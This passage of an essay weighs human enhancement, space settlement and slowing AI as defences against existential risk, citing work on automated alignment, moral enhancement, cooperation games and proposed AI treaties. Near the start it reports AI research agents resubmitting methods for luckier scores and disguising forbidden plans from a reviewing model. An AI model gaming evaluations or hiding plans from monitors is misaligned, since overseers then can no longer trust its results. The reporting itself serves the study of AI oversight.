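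For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to design a method. On all seven faults they worked on, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

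In a comparison more relevant to human-machine teams, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so the human ideas added nothing measurable, much as in the later years of freestyle chess. However, all the agents had read the same research by people.

Using an older model to correct a more capable one also worked reasonably well. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised that version's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result may overstate how safe the model became.

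### Who would check the machines?

The agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods they submitted, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, they resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. The agents, the reviewing program and the program that confirmed the cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. When the researcher and the reviewer are the same model, they may overlook the same mistakes. Using a reviewer from another company would help, unless both companies trained their models in similar ways.

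People had chosen the tests, so the agents always had a measure of success. In his talk *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) described a similar division of work, which he credited to David Brin, in which computers supply the processing power and people supply the goals. Chen and colleagues propose something close to this, with people building the tests and refining the most promising methods. They also point out that the approach is limited, because if a fault is new or very rare, no test for it exists and the agents have nothing to improve.

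*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, examines what could happen when success is harder to measure. Even if the agents were honest and worked hard, their research could contain systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors noticed. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing it was safe. A failed search would be less dangerous because everyone would know it had failed.

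The need for people therefore depends on the problem. If there is a reliable way to test responses, machines may soon find them without enhanced people, and perhaps without much human help. Otherwise, somebody has to judge the arguments for each response, and more intelligent people would be useful for that. Embryo selection won't produce them before the 2050s, and an implant that types for its user wouldn't help that person read or reason faster.

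Checking also takes time. A person who spent an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would need about 40 working weeks. Reviewers could save most of that time by reading only the winning methods, but they would then rely on the tests and the automated reviewers to pick the right ones.

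## Would smarter people make technology safer or only faster?

More intelligent people might notice dangers and find defences against them sooner. They might also design institutions that rivals would join, which would directly address the pacing problem. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a broader version of this hope from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who expects many kinds of enhancement to make people more productive. This would benefit even those who never used the enhancements, through lower prices, faster science and help against pandemics and climate change. Few would say that earlier generations should have gone without writing and schools, which brought similar benefits but also helped people build weapons.

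Speeding up science also speeds up dangerous science. A biologist who can design a vaccine in half the time can probably design a virus in half the time too. So even if enhanced people found protections that nobody can find today (B3), they would make technology safer only if they improved protection by more than they sped up the danger (B5).

### When haste helps

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a device that speeds up everything equally. It would make no difference, because the same events would happen in the same order. Enhancement can therefore make people safer only by speeding up some things more than others. Bostrom's general rule, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow down technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it.

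Whether a general speed-up of history would help depends on the kind of risk. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from step risks, which come once, during a transition. Asteroid impacts are a state risk, and so is nuclear war between countries with no authority above them. The size of a step risk depends mostly on preparation, and speed may do little to reduce it, just as running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks creating superintelligence might be a step risk.

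Suppose state risks carry a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe every year until people develop the technology to remove them. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. If enhancement shortens the wait to 50 years, the total risk falls to about 9.5%.

Suppose that people must also take a dangerous step at the end of the wait, and that a full century of preparation would reduce the step risk to 10%. Halving the wait lowers the combined risk only if the step risk stays below about 18.6%. If the lost preparation raised it to 20%, people would be slightly safer waiting the whole century. Haste reduces a step risk only when people's understanding of the danger grows faster than their ability to create it.

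Bostrom thinks present state risk is low and that a decade's delay would add very little to it. At 0.2% a year, the addition would be about 2%. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from a reading group on the book, relays Kenzi Amodei's objection that the Great Filter counts against this judgement. The Great Filter is whatever prevents nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. A superintelligence that killed its makers would probably spread in their place, and astronomers have seen no sign of one. So if the filter lies in humanity's future, it is more likely to be some other danger, and waiting would be riskier than Bostrom supposes. But the filter may equally lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, so this is weak evidence for hurrying.

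### Fewer years, better used

Enhancement would give people fewer years to prepare but let them do more in each. Smarter researchers work faster, but intelligence hardly speeds up some of the preparation, such as following patients for years after a treatment or waiting for the next election. The table shows a hypothetical danger that takes 20 years of research to create, and a protection that takes ten years of research followed by eight years of this slower work.

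| Effect of enhancement | Protection ready after | Danger arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 20 years |
| All research twice as fast | 13 years | 10 years |
| Protective research twice as fast, dangerous research 25% faster | 13 years | 16 years |

Without enhancement, the protection arrives two years before it is needed, but if enhancement doubles the speed of all research, it arrives three years too late. Enhancement helps only when it speeds up protective research much more than dangerous research.

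Bostrom gives an example of preparation that greater intelligence might not speed up. In it, a new weapon would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Before the weapon arrived, countries would need to learn to live in peace, as the members of the European Union did after centuries of fighting. If smarter people learned this no faster, enhancement would only bring the weapon sooner.

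Bostrom thinks smarter people would speed up work on controlling a superintelligence more than they would speed up AI itself. AI developers can make progress by trial and error, so time and patience can substitute for brilliance. The control problem leaves much less room for trial and error because nobody can practise on a superintelligence beforehand, so the work calls for foresight and theory. He also expects smarter people to be more likely to recognise the problem and give it priority, and to be better at carrying out whatever solutions had been found by then.

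Bostrom tentatively concludes that enhancement is desirable, at least for reducing the existential risk from superintelligence. He extends this to other dangers that call for foresight and abstract reasoning, but not to problems that people solve by adjusting to experience or by building institutions over generations. Much of regulation develops in those two ways, so on his account enhancement would help people invent protections but do much less for the slow legislatures and agencies that Marchant describes.

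The claim about trial and error has also become weaker since 2014. Much AI safety research is now experimental, and in the Anthropic study described in the previous section, AI agents found good corrections by testing and revising their ideas. Where people can already test for a fault, safety research is much like other AI research, so there is less reason to think that greater intelligence would speed up safety research more. Bostrom's reasoning is still persuasive for faults that would appear only in a system too powerful to test safely.

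### Is it easier to harm than to protect?

Bostrom mostly analyzes whether people will be ready, while the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry more about people who want to do harm. The philosopher John Harris summarizes and attacks their 2008 argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). They claim that it is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups acquire the means to harm millions, and among billions of people a few are bound to want to. Cognitive enhancement would speed up the science, so they conclude that it makes this danger worse until somebody finds an effective way to improve people's morals as well.

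The danger grows with the number of people who have the means to destroy humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100 million would do so if they could, which comes to 80 people worldwide. If 1,000 people had the means, the chance that at least one of them was among the 80 would be about 1 in 100,000. If ten million people had the means, it would be nearly 10%. Enhancement could increase the number of people with the means by making it easier for ordinary people to master the necessary biology.

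*Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris, defends their first claim, that it is easier to harm people than to help them. They point out that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but hardly any ever get the chance to save as many, because those people would already have to be in danger. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while a group that released a modified virus in the world's major airports could cause an epidemic much faster. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is removed but stands only if nearly all of them stay in place. The same applies to humanity, because stopping one person from destroying the world saves it only until someone else tries.

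Harris calls the claim "manifestly absurd". He cites Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who helped stop a bomber in 2009, and argues that a vaccine can save more lives than the disease had taken, because it keeps working. Few people are ever in Schuringa's position, so he is a poor example. The vaccine is a better one, since a single discovery can protect billions of people for good. Persson and Savulescu answer that an attacker could choose another disease, such as Ebola.

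Persson and Savulescu seem right that one destructive act is easier than one protective act, but this doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more from extra intelligence. People who want to kill millions are rare and have to work in secret. Their opponents are numerous, and they can share results and spend public money. Enhancement might therefore favour the defenders even though they have the harder job. It would help most clearly against accidents, since a more capable technician is less likely to let a virus escape. Harris notes that incompetence and stupidity are dangerous too, and Persson and Savulescu agree.

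Elizabeth Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, raised a different objection to their argument, which is that developing drugs or genetic changes to make people more moral would require a great deal of science, so slowing science would delay the remedy too. Gordon and Ragonese later raised the same objection in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu underrate the benefits of science. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a gain, which they considered small because life is already good. Fenton answers that life isn't good for people who live with disease or failing crops.

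Fenton adds that refusing enhancement could also lead to disaster. For example, she thinks people will almost certainly fail to solve climate change without it. This example is doubtful, because ordinary engineers have already made solar panels and batteries cheap, and governments still argue about who should pay to replace coal and oil. Better scientists could lower the cost further, but that alone wouldn't settle the argument.

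In their reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu deny that they wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They say that would hardly be coherent, since moral enhancement may depend on it, and they propose directing some of the research it speeds up towards improving morals. But they suspect that technological progress has been harmful on balance since people acquired the means to end all worthwhile life, and will remain so as long as people can't handle those means responsibly. Their proposal therefore depends on whether anyone can make people more moral.

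### The trouble with improving morals

No treatment reliably makes people more moral, and philosophers disagree about what one would have to do. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* suggests a minimal test. A treatment should make people more likely to consider someone else's welfare in one situation, without making them less likely to do so in another or towards someone else. Even this test is hard to pass. Oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, has been a popular candidate, but in 2011 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that Dutch men who inhaled it favoured their own group over outsiders. A drug that made officials more loyal to their own country could make an arms race worse.

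Harris thinks improving people's morals must largely mean improving their thinking, since people often do wrong because they believe something false. If so, one treatment could improve both. But it wouldn't help with someone who understands what a weapon does and wants to use it.

A treatment would also have to reach the right people. If it changed the minds of nine in ten of the 80 would-be destroyers in the example above, it would cut the risk from 10% to about 1%. But these people are the least likely to volunteer, so the treatment would probably have to be compulsory. Fenton reports that Persson and Savulescu endorsed compulsory treatment in 2008. Screening everyone for murderous intentions would be an alternative, but it would also be intrusive.

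The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects in *Better living through chemistry* that the people running such a programme would have power over everyone they treated. Savulescu and Persson had imagined a "God machine" that would intervene only when somebody chose to act immorally. Sparrow argues that people could be unfree even if the machine never intervened, because they would still live under its control. He expects real technologies for shaping behaviour to do much more harm than good. His worry is especially serious here, because a government that could make its citizens incapable of resisting might rule forever.

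### Do governments lack intelligence or agreement?

Regulation is sometimes delayed because people fail to see a problem or lack the skill to solve it. Smarter legislators might have avoided the mistake in Marchant's ozone example, and more capable experts might have finished the technical standards for Europe's AI Act sooner. Intelligence would have helped less with the Delaney Clause, which Congress left in place long after regulators knew it no longer made sense. And if Vinge was right that governments will keep developing a technology they fear because a rival might get it first, understanding the danger better won't stop them, and more intelligence would help only if it made rivals better at cooperating.

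Economists study such conflicts with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) uses a version in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 48 units if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player earns 12 and the other earns 50. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Two AI companies deciding whether to slow down can face a similar choice.

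Players who meet repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, since a defector may lose the other player's cooperation later. Proto and colleagues recruited 792 students for a series of experiments with repeated games. In the main one, participants took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play for 45 minutes. Higher and lower scorers played in separate sessions and didn't know how the researchers had grouped them. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended, they played a new partner.

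The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at about the same rate at first, but the higher scorers ended up cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%. The lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up a valuable partnership for two extra units. Proto and colleagues liken this to "goal neglect", in which people know a rule but fail to follow it. In mixed sessions, cooperation rose in both groups, and the researchers suggest that the higher scorers were teaching the others, partly by punishing defection more consistently.

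Intelligence made much less difference when the game was likely to end soon. With only a 50% chance of another round, cooperation stayed low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The payoffs help explain why. At a 75% chance of another round, a player who cooperates until the partner defects does better than one who always defects, as long as at least about 16% of partners use the same cooperative strategy. At 50%, that share has to be about 38%, so cooperating takes much more trust. Proto and colleagues also tried two games in which breaking an established agreement brought no immediate gain, and the groups did about equally well.

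These results suggest that intelligence would help rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time, such as countries that trade and inspect each other's laboratories. It might help very little in a race that each side expects to end with a permanent winner, because the winner may not need the loser's cooperation afterwards. Vinge feared such a race between military programmes.

Unequal enhancement could also damage trust. In a later experiment, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted weaker partners less. In a game where players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes and their payoffs differed little, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Enhanced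 and unenhanced negotiators might have the same difficulty, since they would often know who was enhanced.

Laboratory games support only limited conclusions about regulation. The students earned about £20 each, and the researchers sorted them by intelligence rather than raising it. The students could see straight away when a partner had defected, whereas a government can hide a weapons programme for years. Diplomats answer to voters and generals, and companies to shareholders, so a negotiator who sees the value of cooperating may not be free to do it. Cooperation can also harm the public, for example if two clever companies jointly mislead their regulator. The experiments do show that more intelligent people can be better at keeping up a bargain that benefits both sides, but such a bargain may not exist where one side would gain more from winning.

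### Who would regulate enhancement?

Enhancement is also a fast-moving technology, and governments that fail to keep up with AI or engineered viruses may fail to keep up with it too. Some British patients already get around their country's limits on scoring embryos. With stronger methods, governments would face harder decisions, such as who should be enhanced first and how to prevent what Vinge called a "sinister elite". Enhanced regulators might make those decisions better, but unenhanced ones would have to approve the first enhancements. If each generation of regulators needs a more intelligent one to govern the technology that produced it, regulation will never catch up.

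Research on enhancement can also speed up other technologies. Bostrom calls this a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to lead to another. Methods for selecting or editing genes that affect intelligence would also work for other traits, such as obedience, which an authoritarian government might prefer. Research on copying human brains could produce AI that uses some of the brain's methods without copying any person's motives, and Bostrom thinks this might be less safe than AI designed from scratch. People who map brains to keep up with AI could therefore help AI get further ahead.

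Enhancement would itself need regulating, but if it is much less dangerous than the technology it is supposed to control, imperfect rules may be good enough, as they have been for schools. Choosing embryos to gain a few IQ points is probably one such case, and legislators would have decades to react before the children grew up. But a method that weak and slow would be little use against a danger that could arrive within twenty years. A method powerful enough to help in time would have to enhance many people quickly, before regulators had learned much about its harms, and it might be hard to reverse once enhanced people held important jobs.

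## Do both options need technology to be slowed first?

If superintelligence arrives around 2030, neither escape can be ready in time unless somebody delays it. The condition given earlier, *s* + *L* < *T*, shows how long the delay must last. If governments or companies hold a technology back for *D* years, the danger arrives after *T* + *D* years, so the delay has to satisfy

*D* > *s* + *L* − *T*.

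AI is the easiest danger to use when checking whether both options need technology to be slowed first, because forecasters publish dates for the arrival of advanced AI, which nobody can do for a nuclear war.

### Lead times and forecasts

| Response | When it could protect people | Who must agree | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient settlement | 2036 on Musk's date for the Moon, about 2120 on a cautious one | A company or space agency, and its government | The settlers, from a few thousand to a million |
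| Biological enhancement | 2052 for embryo selection, 2065 for stronger methods | Parents and clinics, and in many countries legislators | Everyone, if enhanced people find a response |
| Brain interfaces | No credible date | Patients, surgeons and medical regulators | Everyone, on the same condition |
| Slowing or halting AI | Weeks for one company, years for a treaty | One company at first, but eventually the United States, China and nearly everyone else | Everyone, for as long as it lasts |

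In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing. A slower forecast comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Many of them would probably name an earlier year now.

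On the fast forecast, embryo selection needs a delay of at least 22 years, and repeated selection or embryo editing needs 35. On the slow forecast, the delays are 5 and 18 years. These delays are only long enough for the first enhanced children to reach the age of 25. If they then took ten years to solve the problem, the delays would rise to 32 and 45 years on the fast forecast and 15 and 28 on the slow one.

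Under the fast forecast, Musk's lunar city would need AI to be delayed by only six years. But more time would not stop a superintelligence from following the settlers, so slowing AI would mainly give people time to finish a settlement that protects against other dangers. It could also slow construction, because the builders hope to rely on robots and AI.

### Enhancement after a halt

Yudkowsky once wanted to speed up AI development but now wants governments to stop it. He and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, explains what enhancement could add to a halt in AI development.

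Their reason is the alignment problem, which is how to give an AI goals that people could safely live with. Yudkowsky and Soares believe it has a solution, but they think today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Alchemists had the same trouble with gold until failed experiments corrected them, but a failed experiment with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Whoever solves the problem would therefore have to get it right on little evidence, as Einstein did with general relativity long before satellite clocks confirmed it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves.

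This is a more specific version of B3, and Einstein is a mixed example of it. His great ability led him to the right theory, but it didn't stop him from confidently publishing a wrong version in 1913, which he needed two more years to correct.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Enhanced researchers might need decades for the work, and they could not win a six-year race against AI companies. People who dislike enhancement can still support a halt to AI development, which has to come first either way. Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to keep ordinary human motives, which is what worried Vinge, but they concede that a small group might seize power. To guard against this, they would choose visibly altruistic people, put them in a well-designed institution and raise their intelligence slowly, which would make the lead time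 even longer.

*We have to Upgrade*, a forum post from 2023, takes the opposite view. It argues that people will lose control of AI in about six years, so more of them should start working on brain-computer interfaces immediately. On that estimate, the implants would have to work by about 2029. The best reported implants reach around ten bits a second, so Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case.

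MIRI researchers have also drafted a treaty for the halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead it. Nobody could train an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and any training run above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries would also stop research that made AI more capable in general, but they could keep using existing models and building specialised ones.

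The halt would last "potentially decades". Scher and colleagues suggest ending it only after alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology.

### An extra year or two

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, whereas today's models misbehave in ways that people can study.

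Amodei wants this time for present-day researchers. If superintelligence slipped from 2030 to 2032, a child born from a selected embryo in 2027 would be five years old. Even under the AI Futures Project's plan, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence to 2040, that child would be thirteen. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

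In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve future ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait voluntarily. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated that the legally required wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, but on the fast forecast, embryo selection needs a delay more than fifty times the longer of these delays.

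The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver going 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that he had pictured Amodei slowing to 50, but that 85 now seemed more accurate.

They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, nobody needs to wait for enhanced researchers. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

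### Is the case for escape circular?

The need for a halt gives critics a strong objection to both options. Each argument starts from the claim that laws and institutions will not adapt in time (A2 and B2). That claim looks false if governments can hold AI back for decades, and if they can't, both options come too late. In 1955, von Neumann made much the same point about worldwide bans.

But halting a technology may take less skill than regulating it. Regulators who let AI development continue have to judge which models are safe, and Lifland thinks they can't avoid disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. Under a halt, inspectors could count chips and calculations instead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft from outside MIRI, relies on a single worldwide limit for this reason. Governments might manage a crude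 ban even though they couldn't write good detailed rules in time. A2 would then be true of regulation but not of prohibition, and the argument for enhancement would not be circular.

The reply works only to the extent that the ban is simple, and parts of MIRI's draft are not. Its limits on chips are fairly easy to check. Its limits on research are harder to check because they require the kinds of judgement that a simple ban was supposed to avoid: officials would have to decide which work brings superintelligence closer, approve training methods and interview some of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work.

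Agreement on a slowdown is also a long way off. In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Scher and colleagues place a secure line of communication early in the gradual path they sketch, well before any limit on training. They note that the START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. At that pace, an AI treaty would be ready around 2035, which is too late if the fast forecast is right.

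### Holding a ban for decades

A temporary halt also needs a way to end, and enhancement might provide one. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, answers that it can't, since researchers will eventually find cheaper ways to build AI or somebody will get around the ban. Biotechnology will meanwhile improve, so a halt of several decades, unlike Joy's relinquishment, could end with much more intelligent people deciding what happens next.

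Enhancement could also make a ban easier to accept. In the comments on the forum post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one reader hopes that genetic engineering will offer people "an alternative vision" to human-level AI, since they could look forward to many human geniuses instead. Another worries that a pause might begin before anyone has a plan for using it.

Enhancement depends on the halt, but a halt could go ahead without it. Scher and colleagues list what people should work on during the halt, including alignment, misuse and the concentration of power, and enhancement isn't on the list. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several options, but any of the others might provide a way out of the halt sooner.

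The greatest difficulty is making the ban last. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by two-thirds every year. If that continued, one chip could do the work of the permitted sixteen after about two and a half years. After 22 years, the time embryo selection needs on the fast forecast, the computing needed would have fallen about 30-billion-fold. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but it explains why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If the restrictions held the improvement to 10% a year, the computing needed would fall only about eightfold in 22 years, and inspectors might cope.

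Treaties on nuclear weapons have a mixed record over such periods. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their intermediate-range missiles permanently, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. The agreement lasted 32 years, which is long enough for embryo selection but not for the stronger methods. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but a ban on superintelligence might collapse after a single one.

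A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have a 64% chance of lasting 22 years and a 49% chance of lasting 35. At 5% a year, the chances would be 32% and 17%. To discourage countries from leaving, MIRI's draft requires them to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy their AI chips. But a country determined to build superintelligence could refuse, and the others would then have to choose between sanctions, sabotage and force.

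### Defences and faster institutions

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would put defences first. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed d/acc, which Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* spells out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom, he advises speeding up protective technologies, but he adds that they shouldn't concentrate power. Typical examples are better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*, he prefers such technologies to centralised control.

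Defences, at least those against disease, take much less time to develop than the means to leave Earth or enhance the mind. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, although most of the world waited longer for a dose. Schools can also filter their air without waiting for a treaty.

Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons are far cheaper to use than to defend against, and they suggest that biological weapons may be among them. Attackers may also have better tools for a while, even where defenders eventually win, and superintelligence might invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. These are good reasons not to rely on defences alone, especially against superintelligence, but they hardly count against building them. An air filter works even on a virus that nobody has identified, and similar protection against unidentified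 threats was one of the attractions of a distant settlement.

Buterin doesn't rely on defences alone. In January 2025 he proposed making users, developers and deployers of AI legally liable for harm and, if that wasn't enough, building a "soft pause" into industrial hardware. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that the pause could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%. He wanted it to last a year or two. At the historical rate of improvement, developers would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four, so the pause could allow time to build defences but not to raise a generation of enhanced children.

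Faster institutions would address the pacing problem more directly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. One of his remedies is to place outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, as some governments do with bank supervisors, so that they would see evidence of danger when it appeared instead of years later. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he also favours checkpoints that would stop a model at a set level of ability until there was evidence that it was safe. Such a rule needn't go out of date as quickly as one written for a particular product. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he wants companies to agree on standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

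Evaluators can start work within months, and Anthropic has already begun working with some. But they can only report their findings, and someone with the power to stop a company still has to act on them.

### When the escapes are still worth funding

A long wait for advanced AI would help enhancement most. If the slow forecast is right, embryo selection misses the date by only five years, and a modest slowdown could make up the difference. Researchers would also learn more by following the children already born than by waiting for a treaty, since every year they delay starting adds to *s*.

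A settlement makes more sense against a slow or recurring danger, such as the cycles of collapse that Vinge described or a nuclear threat that lasts for centuries. An AI treaty would not remove those dangers, and a settlement finished in 2120 could still be useful. For now, the best things to fund are probably cheap experiments on reproduction and sealed habitats, which would shorten the time needed to build a settlement.

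Either option could also be a backup if another response failed. A settlement might save some people if vaccines didn't stop a pandemic. Enhancement could help if a halt to AI development held for thirty years but alignment researchers made no progress, though not if the halt collapsed early.

The value of a second line depends on the product of several probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that superintelligence comes late enough for enhanced people to help, a 20% chance that the first response fails, and a 10% chance that enhanced people would then succeed. Enhancement would have a 0.8% chance of preventing the catastrophe. With eight billion lives at stake, that is 64 million expected lives saved, enough to justify a large research budget. But if the programme took enough money or talent from the first response to raise that response's chance of failure from 20% to 21%, it would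 do more harm than good.
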